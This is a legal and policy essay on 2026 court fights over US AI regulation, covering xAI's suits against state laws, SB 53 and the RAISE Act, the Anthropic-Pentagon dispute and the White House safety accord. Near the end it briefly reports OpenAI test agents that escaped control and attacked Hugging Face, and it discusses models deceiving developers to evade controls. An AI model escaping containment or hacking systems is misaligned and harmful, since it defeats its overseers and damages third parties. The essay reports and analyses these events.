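On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in central California refused a preliminary injunction against the state's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He classified the summaries the law requires as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. xAI had said that California wanted to expose data full of bias, but the judge traced that language to a labor federation that supported the bill, not to any legislator. He found no sign in the statute that the state wanted to change what Grok says.

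Bernal was tempted to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test but chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which made the case closer, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He thought it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but said that evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law demanded too much. xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. On vagueness, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

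California can therefore enforce the law while the case continues. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's ruling, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not published a decision ten days later.

California responds on appeal that informing the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that companies keep information about their systems to themselves and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens." Its position shows that people can support free speech without sharing xAI's view of disclosure. Legal Advocates for Safe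 Science & Technology also filed a brief for the state, backed by 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

The AB 587 decision binds the panel hearing this appeal, but it doesn't clearly help xAI. Dates, sizes and licenses are facts that a company can report without taking a side. xAI has a better argument about the few topics that call for more judgment, such as how each dataset serves the system's "intended purpose."

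### A single national rule

The federal government's main argument is that AI rules should be set nationally rather than state by state. A developer trains a frontier model once and serves it to the whole country. If New York requires a particular safety procedure, the developer will probably follow it everywhere, so people in Texas live under a rule made by legislators they cannot vote out. Large companies can afford lawyers to track every state's requirements, but a startup may not be able to. The president's executive order of December 11, 2025 rests on this concern. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order treats a "patchwork" of state rules as a greater obstacle to innovation than a light national standard.

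The order told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026. Her memorandum defined its "sole responsibility" as challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to send the task force a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11.

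The Task Force has a legal problem, however. Federal law can normally preempt, or displace, state law only through a statute from Congress or a regulation that a statute authorizes. An executive order is neither, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that this one does not itself preempt anything. Congress has considered bills that would preempt state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, while barring states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Without a national rule like this, a court that struck down a state law would usually leave no rule in its place.

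The government can also argue that a patchwork of state laws violates the Constitution directly. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce as a limit on the states. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade in a way that clearly outweighs the local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. After that decision, a developer can't win just by showing that one state's rule affects its business everywhere.

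The states' reply is partly about federalism. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 24 state attorneys general opposed a separate attempt to preempt their laws through the Federal Communications Commission. They cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government, and said their offices are the first to hear from injured consumers. States have also kept passing laws, and six months after the order they were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

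### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act became the first test of the federal strategy. It required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, meaning those involved in decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, health care or housing. According to the executive order, which named no other state's AI law, the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

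xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026), said the state was trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems." Besides free speech, the company relied on the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The equal protection claim was about an exemption in the law for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that Colorado had banned some discrimination while approving other kinds.

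The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. It could do so only because the suit included an equal protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States enter such a case if the attorney general certifies that it is of general public importance, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Department argued that a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system by race or sex to avoid them, so a law against discrimination would itself cause discrimination. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that nobody should have to "alter truthful output" for the sake of diversity policies.

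This objection is serious against a law that infers discrimination from unequal results alone, but weaker against a duty of reasonable care, which a developer might meet by testing its system and correcting errors. A model's prediction is also not necessarily truthful. For example, a hiring model trained on a biased employer's past decisions will repeat that bias.

No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the agreement on April 27. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a bill replacing the Act before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and concentrates on transparency and consumer rights. The lawsuit doesn't fully explain the change, since the legislature had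 already postponed the Act once when xAI sued.

The agreement may matter more than the repeal, because it also covers whatever law replaced the Act. The attorney general may not bring cases over violations that occur earlier than 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its regulations to make that request, and the docket showed no request by mid-November. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could delay it. A company could then break the new law during the pause and never face a penalty. The wording of the order doesn't limit the pause to one company, although Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes it as protecting xAI.

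The administration kept campaigning against the old Act after its repeal. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out the Act. The administration's view that states may not shape a model's answers can seem inconsistent with its demand that Anthropic drop its own limits on Claude. The administration can reply that a customer may ask for things a regulator may not require, although Judge Lin found that the government went far beyond the role of a customer.

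### Deepfake laws

Laws about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) restrict content directly, so they usually face strict scrutiny. California lost both of the main suits over its 2024 election laws. AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued, and Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of the law in October 2024. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but thought the law was far too broad, because it also covered satire and critics could answer a false video with more speech. He struck the law down in August 2025. That month he also ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230.

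Minnesota's 2023 ban on election deepfakes is still in force only because state representative Mary Franson, who challenged it, waited 16 months after it passed to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit ruled against her on February 9 because the delay undercut her claim of urgency.

Another Minnesota law comes closer to regulating AI developers. It took effect on August 1, 2026, and forbids companies to let users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI sued on July 27 over its image generator, Grok Imagine. The company called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban" on speech and on the tools for making images, according to CBS News.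 In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), a critic of both Musk and "nudify" apps agreed that the law was not narrowly tailored.

Minnesota had two main answers. First, it argued that the legislature had passed the law almost unanimously, and that courts harm the public when they block statutes adopted by its elected representatives. Second, xAI had challenged the whole law before anyone enforced it, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) argued that under *Moody* such a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. The second argument is strong, because many of the law's likely uses concern sexual images of real children, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. xAI said that Grok already had "rigorous protections" against making such images, and it has sued users who allegedly got around them.

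The Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos by filing a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported in August. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction, finding that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. But on October 2, after the ban had been in force for two months, the Eighth Circuit put it on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

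### Laws on developers' safety practices

Laws about how developers manage dangerous capabilities have so far fared better, mainly because nobody appears to have challenged the leading ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of late November 2026, there were no reported lawsuits by developers or the Justice Department against SB 53 or RAISE. One likely reason is that several leading developers already published safety frameworks, so complying requires little extra work.

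Mondaq expects the federal government to call RAISE's framework and disclosure duties compelled speech. The best precedent for this argument is the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, about a California law that made online companies report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content. The court applied strict scrutiny because the state was making companies give opinions on a contested subject and using the companies to police speech. A developer could similarly argue that a duty to assess whether its model poses a catastrophic risk compels an opinion on a subject about which experts disagree.

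The safety laws differ because they mostly address physical harms, such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build, and the state isn't asking which ideas are harmful. Reporting an accident to a state office resembles what airlines and chemical plants already do, and a judge would probably treat the report as a factual disclosure. The published risk assessments are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the incident reports. A duty to follow the safety framework would be easier still to defend, because it regulates what a company does with its systems and not what it says about them. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers likewise regulate an employer's conduct.

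The patchwork argument is weak against these laws too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two now have largely the same scope and core requirements, so a developer can comply with both at once. It also argues that RAISE is more likely to survive a Commerce Clause challenge, because it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit.

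New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the deadline for large developers to register with the state, and Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company that wants a court to block the law before it takes effect has little time left, and a New York judge could count the delay against the company, as Judge Frank did with xAI.

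## The case for statutes and agency rules instead of lawsuits

Critics of AI litigation want more laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They think legislatures and agencies should decide what developers owe the public and what the military may do with AI, and judges should only enforce those decisions. The Anthropic dispute gives these critics a good example. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit had to rule for one side under two procurement statutes that Congress wrote, according to Quartz (2026), to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries. Neither statute addresses whether an American supplier may limit what the military does with its software, and Judge Lin did not decide whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons.

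### Why some problems suit judges badly

The best-known argument for this view comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argued that courts work because each party can present evidence and reasoned arguments for a ruling in its favor. He thought they work badly on what he called polycentric problems, which have many parts that depend on one another. He gave the example of a collector who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares." A museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellini, so nobody can argue sensibly about one painting at a time. He compared such problems to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere.

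Fuller thought almost every lawsuit has some of this in it, so his limit is a matter of degree, and the AI cases vary widely. The woman who asked a judge to keep her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account blocked wanted an order that affected three parties. Public Citizen and its allies want a judge to stop five companies from developing any new model, which would affect their customers, their employees and every competitor the order did not bind. Judge Lin's order was much closer to the account block, because it told agencies to stop punishing one company and left purchasing to the Department of War. A judge who tried to decide which contractors could use Claude for which tasks would have faced the web of connected choices Fuller described. The D.C. Circuit majority avoided that by accepting a "clean break," although it could have sent the question back to the Department.

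In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), Donald Horowitz, a lawyer and political scientist, examined how judges learn facts. He distinguished historical facts, meaning what happened between the parties, from social facts, the recurring patterns of behavior on which a policy depends. Trials are good for establishing what happened but worse for predicting how thousands of people outside the courtroom will respond to a new rule, and judges seldom find out later whether their predictions were correct. Litigants may also be unusual, so a judge can base a general rule on an unrepresentative case.

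The Anthropic record only partly supports Horowitz. Litigation exposed a technical mistake that the Department's own process had missed, which was the belief that Anthropic could shut off Claude during an operation. But the D.C. Circuit majority also had to predict whether a developer that objects to a use will train that objection into later models. It based this prediction on one company's record, and its ruling will guide cases about other suppliers.

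The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg doubted that court victories change much without help. He showed in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that in 1963–64, almost a decade after *Brown v. Board of Education*, only about 1.2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. By 1972–73, more than 90 percent did. In the meantime, Congress had barred discrimination in federally funded programs and begun giving schools large sums that they could lose by discriminating. The Supreme Court also contributed with its toughest desegregation rulings, in 1968 and 1971. This evidence suggests that courts and legislatures achieve most when they pursue the same goal. The administration opposes Judge Lin's ruling and Congress has not backed it with a statute, so by Rosenberg's reasoning it should have a limited effect.

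In *Regulation by Litigation* (2009), Andrew Morriss, Bruce Yandle and Andrew Dorchak argue that officials use lawsuits to obtain rules they could not easily have issued, and so avoid the public comment and review that rulemaking requires. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency settled with seven makers of truck engines over software that had cut emissions in tests but not on the highway. The settlement required companies to meet a stricter standard in October 2002, 15 months before the regulation would have applied. Trucking firms, which were not part of the settlement, rushed to buy older engines before the deadline.

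The same thing could happen with AI if OpenAI settled California's suit over its escaped test agents by agreeing to new testing procedures. Those procedures could become the standard for the whole industry, even though rival developers and independent researchers had no chance to comment on them. However, federal agencies can also skip public comment without suing anyone. Hegseth set his "any lawful use" policy in an internal memorandum, and the government did not have to defend its enforcement of the policy in public until it appeared before Judge Lin.

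### Why others want courts to act anyway

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, defended judges against this kind of criticism in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976). He pointed out that judges in school, prison and antitrust cases were no longer just settling private disputes. They heard from many parties, focused on future conduct, encouraged the parties to negotiate a remedy and then supervised it for years. Chayes thought judges had advantages in this role. They are insulated from political pressure, they can fit a remedy to one situation, and opposing lawyers test the information they receive. They must also respond to anyone with a valid claim, while a legislature can ignore a problem indefinitely.

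Chayes's account weakens Fuller's objection, because parties can negotiate over an interdependent problem while a judge supervises them. The objection still holds in part, because people outside the negotiation have no say, as the truck engine settlement shows.

Some scholars go further and argue that courts properly fill gaps that legislatures leave. Malcolm Feeley and Edward Rubin's *Judicial Policy Making and the Modern State* (1998) describes how federal judges, starting in the 1960s, worked out detailed standards for prisons that state legislatures had neglected for generations. Neil Komesar argues in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that a critic who shows that courts handle a problem badly must also show that some other institution would handle it better.

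That rule matters here because Congress has been slow, as Senator Elissa Slotkin admitted when she said that "Congress is behind" in limiting military AI (Office of Sen. Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force*, 2026). The case for statutes and rules therefore depends on what they contain.

### What the rules for frontier models require

Three sets of binding rules now cover frontier developers, along with one set of voluntary promises:

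| Channel | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), in force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York), in force from January 1, 2027 | Largely the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
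| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2, 2025 | Document the model and summarize its training data; for the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| White House accord, signed September 29, 2026 | Set up internal controls, an internal safety team, an outside audit and board oversight | None | None |

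SB 53 is a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. SB 53's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law lets each of these developers decide what goes in its safety framework, but penalizes any that break their own framework or make false statements about it.

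Only the attorney general can seek those penalties, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can sue themselves. In both situations a judge decides whether a company broke a rule that legislators wrote, the division of labor that critics of litigation want.

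The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at $500 million, the threshold for SB 53's heaviest duties, and a smaller share for larger companies. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3 percent is $300 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a regulator.

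There is little enforcement to judge so far. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and New York's law has not taken effect. California will publish its first summaries of safety incidents, anonymized and combined, in 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how fully developers report them.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

The federal government has chosen a voluntary accord with AI companies over binding rules. When President Trump announced it, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works,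 an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Nobody set a deadline for the auditors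 to finish their work. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, wrote the memorandum that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

Such arrangements can lapse easily, as an earlier set of promises shows. In 2023, fifteen companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action." They led to an executive order that is now defunct, and Congress never put the commitments into a statute.

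A public promise can still have legal force indirectly. If a company said it had working controls when it did not, a state could accuse it of deceiving customers, as several states already accuse OpenAI of doing. Nobody could sue to enforce the accord, but it would then matter in court as evidence.

### Which of the 2026 disputes these rules would have settled

California's suit over OpenAI's escaped agents comes closest to what these rules cover. Even so, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Without an injury, the developer must report if the model deceived it to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The White House accord addresses the problem more directly. Its signatories promised to ensure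 that their models do not hack into other systems, but no regulator can penalize them under the accord for failing.

The safety laws do little for the families who sued over suicides. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Since January 2026, another California law, SB 243, has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets injured users sue. Adam Raine died before SB 243 took effect, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant, not a companion chatbot.

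None of these rules determines whether a developer may refuse a military use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate what developers disclose and how they manage catastrophic risks, not federal purchasing. The EU's lawmakers excluded systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes from the AI Act. The accord does not cover the terms on which its signatories sell to the government. Hegseth could have issued the same ultimatum even if all four had been in force in February 2026.

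### Congress and the limits on military AI

On the day that ultimatum expired, Representative George Whitesides wrote to Hegseth that the Department risked sidestepping congressional oversight (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026). A group of leaders in national security, business and technology told the armed services committees that using Section 3252 against an American company departed profoundly from the law's purpose (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026).

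Representative Sam Liccardo made the first attempt to write this into law. He proposed barring agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to let the government use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. A House committee rejected the proposal 25 to 16, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

Senate Democrats tried to limit the military instead of protecting the supplier. Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, would forbid the Department to use AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision." The secretary could waive the ban on autonomous killing for a year at a time, but only if he certified that the chance of a result the commander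 did not intend "does not exceed the documented error rate of trained human operators" doing the same work. Officials would therefore have to measure reliability, which Anthropic and the Department had disputed in Claude's case.

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a milder approach in its version of the annual defense bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Republican majority accepted language drawn mostly from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text would require that a person be able to intervene or shut weapons down, create a record of failures and near misses, and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also urge the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee had not tried to regulate this area before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic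 Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

The Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would forbid tracking people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." Anything already legal would stay legal, so this limit does not address Anthropic's worry about gaps in existing law. *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes a critic named González, who called it "misleading" to suggest that the pending legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI.

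Even a weak ban would change the contract dispute, because a use that Congress forbids is no longer a "lawful use." A supplier that accepted the Department's clause would then get the ban without negotiating for it. Its rivals would too, so the Department could not avoid the ban by switching suppliers.

Much would still depend on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. The phrase comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which has never defined it clearly. On June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Slotkin's bill guards against the effects of a rewrite by requiring consistency with the version dated January 25, 2023. The Senate committee would put the existing review process and several design requirements into law, which would limit how far a new directive could loosen them.

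The House version of the defense bill asks for less. It would tell the Pentagon to update its own policies and would leave most of the details to officials. The update would cover software that recommends targets or supports planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from both chambers usually have to settle the differences before either version can become law.

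Whitesides drafted the proposal that comes closest to the Anthropic dispute. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) grouped it with dozens of other amendments for a single vote in June. It would amend Section 3252 to require the Department to notify a domestic supplier, share the basis for the proposed action as far as security allowed, and give the company 30 days to reply. It would also forbid excluding such a supplier for "declining to waive, or declining to renegotiate" a term of a federal contract. Anthropic did that when it kept its two bans. Under this rule, Judge Lin would not have needed to examine the officials' motives or decide how the First Amendment applies to a contractor.

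However, the amendment would change only Section 3252. Unless Congress also changed Section 4713, the statute at issue in the D.C. Circuit, a secretary could still use it to exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term.

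## Do court cases change what AI systems are used for?

Arguments for and against AI lawsuits mostly assume that rulings change how people use AI systems. Rosenberg's figures on school desegregation are a reason to check that assumption. A company or agency that changes course after a lawsuit may have been about to do so anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the suit, but evidence can include whether the change began before the suit and whether companies that weren't sued also made it.

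### Claude's removal from military systems

On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. US forces used Claude in that weekend's attack on Iran and kept using it afterward, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. Anthropic did not sue until March 9, so this continued use was due to Trump's six-month phase-out, not a court order.

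Replacing Claude was slow. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on March 4 that Palantir had used Anthropic's tools to build parts of its Maven Smart System, which analyzes intelligence and helps target weapons. Staff had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

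The Department began work on replacing Anthropic's models before any judge had ruled. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said that it was working to install other models but would need more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026).

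Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 did not visibly slow this down. Within hours, Under Secretary Emil Michael posted that the supply chain risk designation was still "in full force and effect" under Section 4713. In Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that her order could also be read as stopping the Department from enforcing that designation, but that some lawyers he had consulted thought only the D.C. Circuit could. The Department acted on Michael's reading, and the D.C. Circuit left it free to continue by refusing a stay in April.

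Michael said in June that the Department had completed about two-thirds of the move, according to MeriTalk. On September 10 he said it was about 90 percent complete and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October the Department had stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report summarized in 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, then said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

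The Department's order in early March set a 180-day limit, which ran out at the start of September, so the Department finished about a month late. 정 attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, not to the injunction. MeriTalk gives a later deadline of September 29, which the Department would have nearly met. Michael and Sankar both have reasons to call the transition painless, but Michael opposed the injunction and would have had every reason to blame it if it had caused the delay. Claude would probably have left military systems at about the same time without the California suit.

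### Contractors and civilian agencies

The suit may have mattered more outside the Department's own systems. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply computing power Anthropic needs to run Claude. Literally enforcing Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could therefore have disrupted Claude for ordinary customers.

The government retreated from that position in court. Its lawyers confirmed that the Department would not end a company's contract because the company used Claude in unrelated work, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026). They also agreed that the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system.

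However, the formal letters of March 4 were already narrower than Hegseth's post, and Anthropic received them before it sued. The suit made the government's lawyers state the limits on the record, and Judge Lin then made them binding. Contractors also gained less than the concessions suggest, because the Section 4713 designation covers more. The purchasing rule implementing it requires a contractor to look for any use of the excluded supplier's products in its Department work, report what it finds within three business days and submit a plan to deal with it within ten. A&O Shearman warned that officials might apply this rule even to code written with Claude.

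Civilian agencies offer better evidence that the injunction had an effect. They had cut off Claude within days of Trump's order. State Department staff received internal instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent the company stop-work orders. Judge Lin's injunction suspended Trump's order from early April. Later that month, the White House budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. NASA, which had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services, had begun deploying Mythos.

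Trump's order would have forbidden this, so the injunction at least removed a legal obstacle. But the government wanted Mythos for cybersecurity and could have made an exception to its own ban. The same news reports said that the National Security Agency was also deploying Mythos. That agency is part of the Department of War, where the Section 4713 designation still applied, so the injunction alone can't explain its decision.

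### The terms that rivals accepted

A developer that rejects the military's terms does little to limit military use of AI if its competitors accept them. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic, ten days before Anthropic sued.

OpenAI published the main terms. The Department may use its models for "all lawful purposes," but OpenAI said they would not be available for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce these limits, it planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances. The contract language relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, and the Department can rewrite its own policy. A few days later, the company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

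Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, and his criticism may be unfair on one point, because OpenAI's software might be able to block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic's bans were only contractual. But under the D.C. Circuit's later reading of Section 4713, blocking lawful requests could expose OpenAI to the same designation.

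The Department also expanded its work with Google and xAI, according to 정. If officials followed Hegseth's January memorandum, all three companies accepted an "any lawful use" clause. In March the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many civilian agencies, proposed a similar term for its AI contracts.

Neither lawsuit stopped the clause from spreading. In California, Anthropic challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation, but not the January memorandum, so the clause could become standard at the Department even while Anthropic was winning in court. The Department might have brought in rivals even if there had been no dispute. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake because the leading developer changes so often, and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better"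 than Claude. He is not neutral, but if he is right, Anthropic would have had trouble regaining the work even after a complete win in court.

### Age checks and parental controls

The companies that families sued over suicides changed their chatbots without a court order. In October 2024, the week Megan Garcia sued, Character Technologies announced new protections for minors and a pop-up message that directed users at risk to a suicide prevention line. In December, days after two Texas families sued, it introduced a separate model for teenagers. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and released them on September 29. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors.

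The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but the companies faced other pressures in the same weeks. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character Technologies and five other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject five days later, and that day OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages. California's legislature had just passed SB 243, the companion chatbot law. Three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already introduced reminders to take breaks and said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognize distress.

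The biggest change came on October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia sued, when Character Technologies said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. One day earlier, a group of senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Judge Conway's refusal to dismiss Garcia's case probably also influenced the company, because it had made a trial more likely.

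Meta, by comparison, changed its chatbots in response to press coverage and political pressure, without facing a similar suit over a teenager's suicide. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Senators demanded an investigation, and about two weeks later the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

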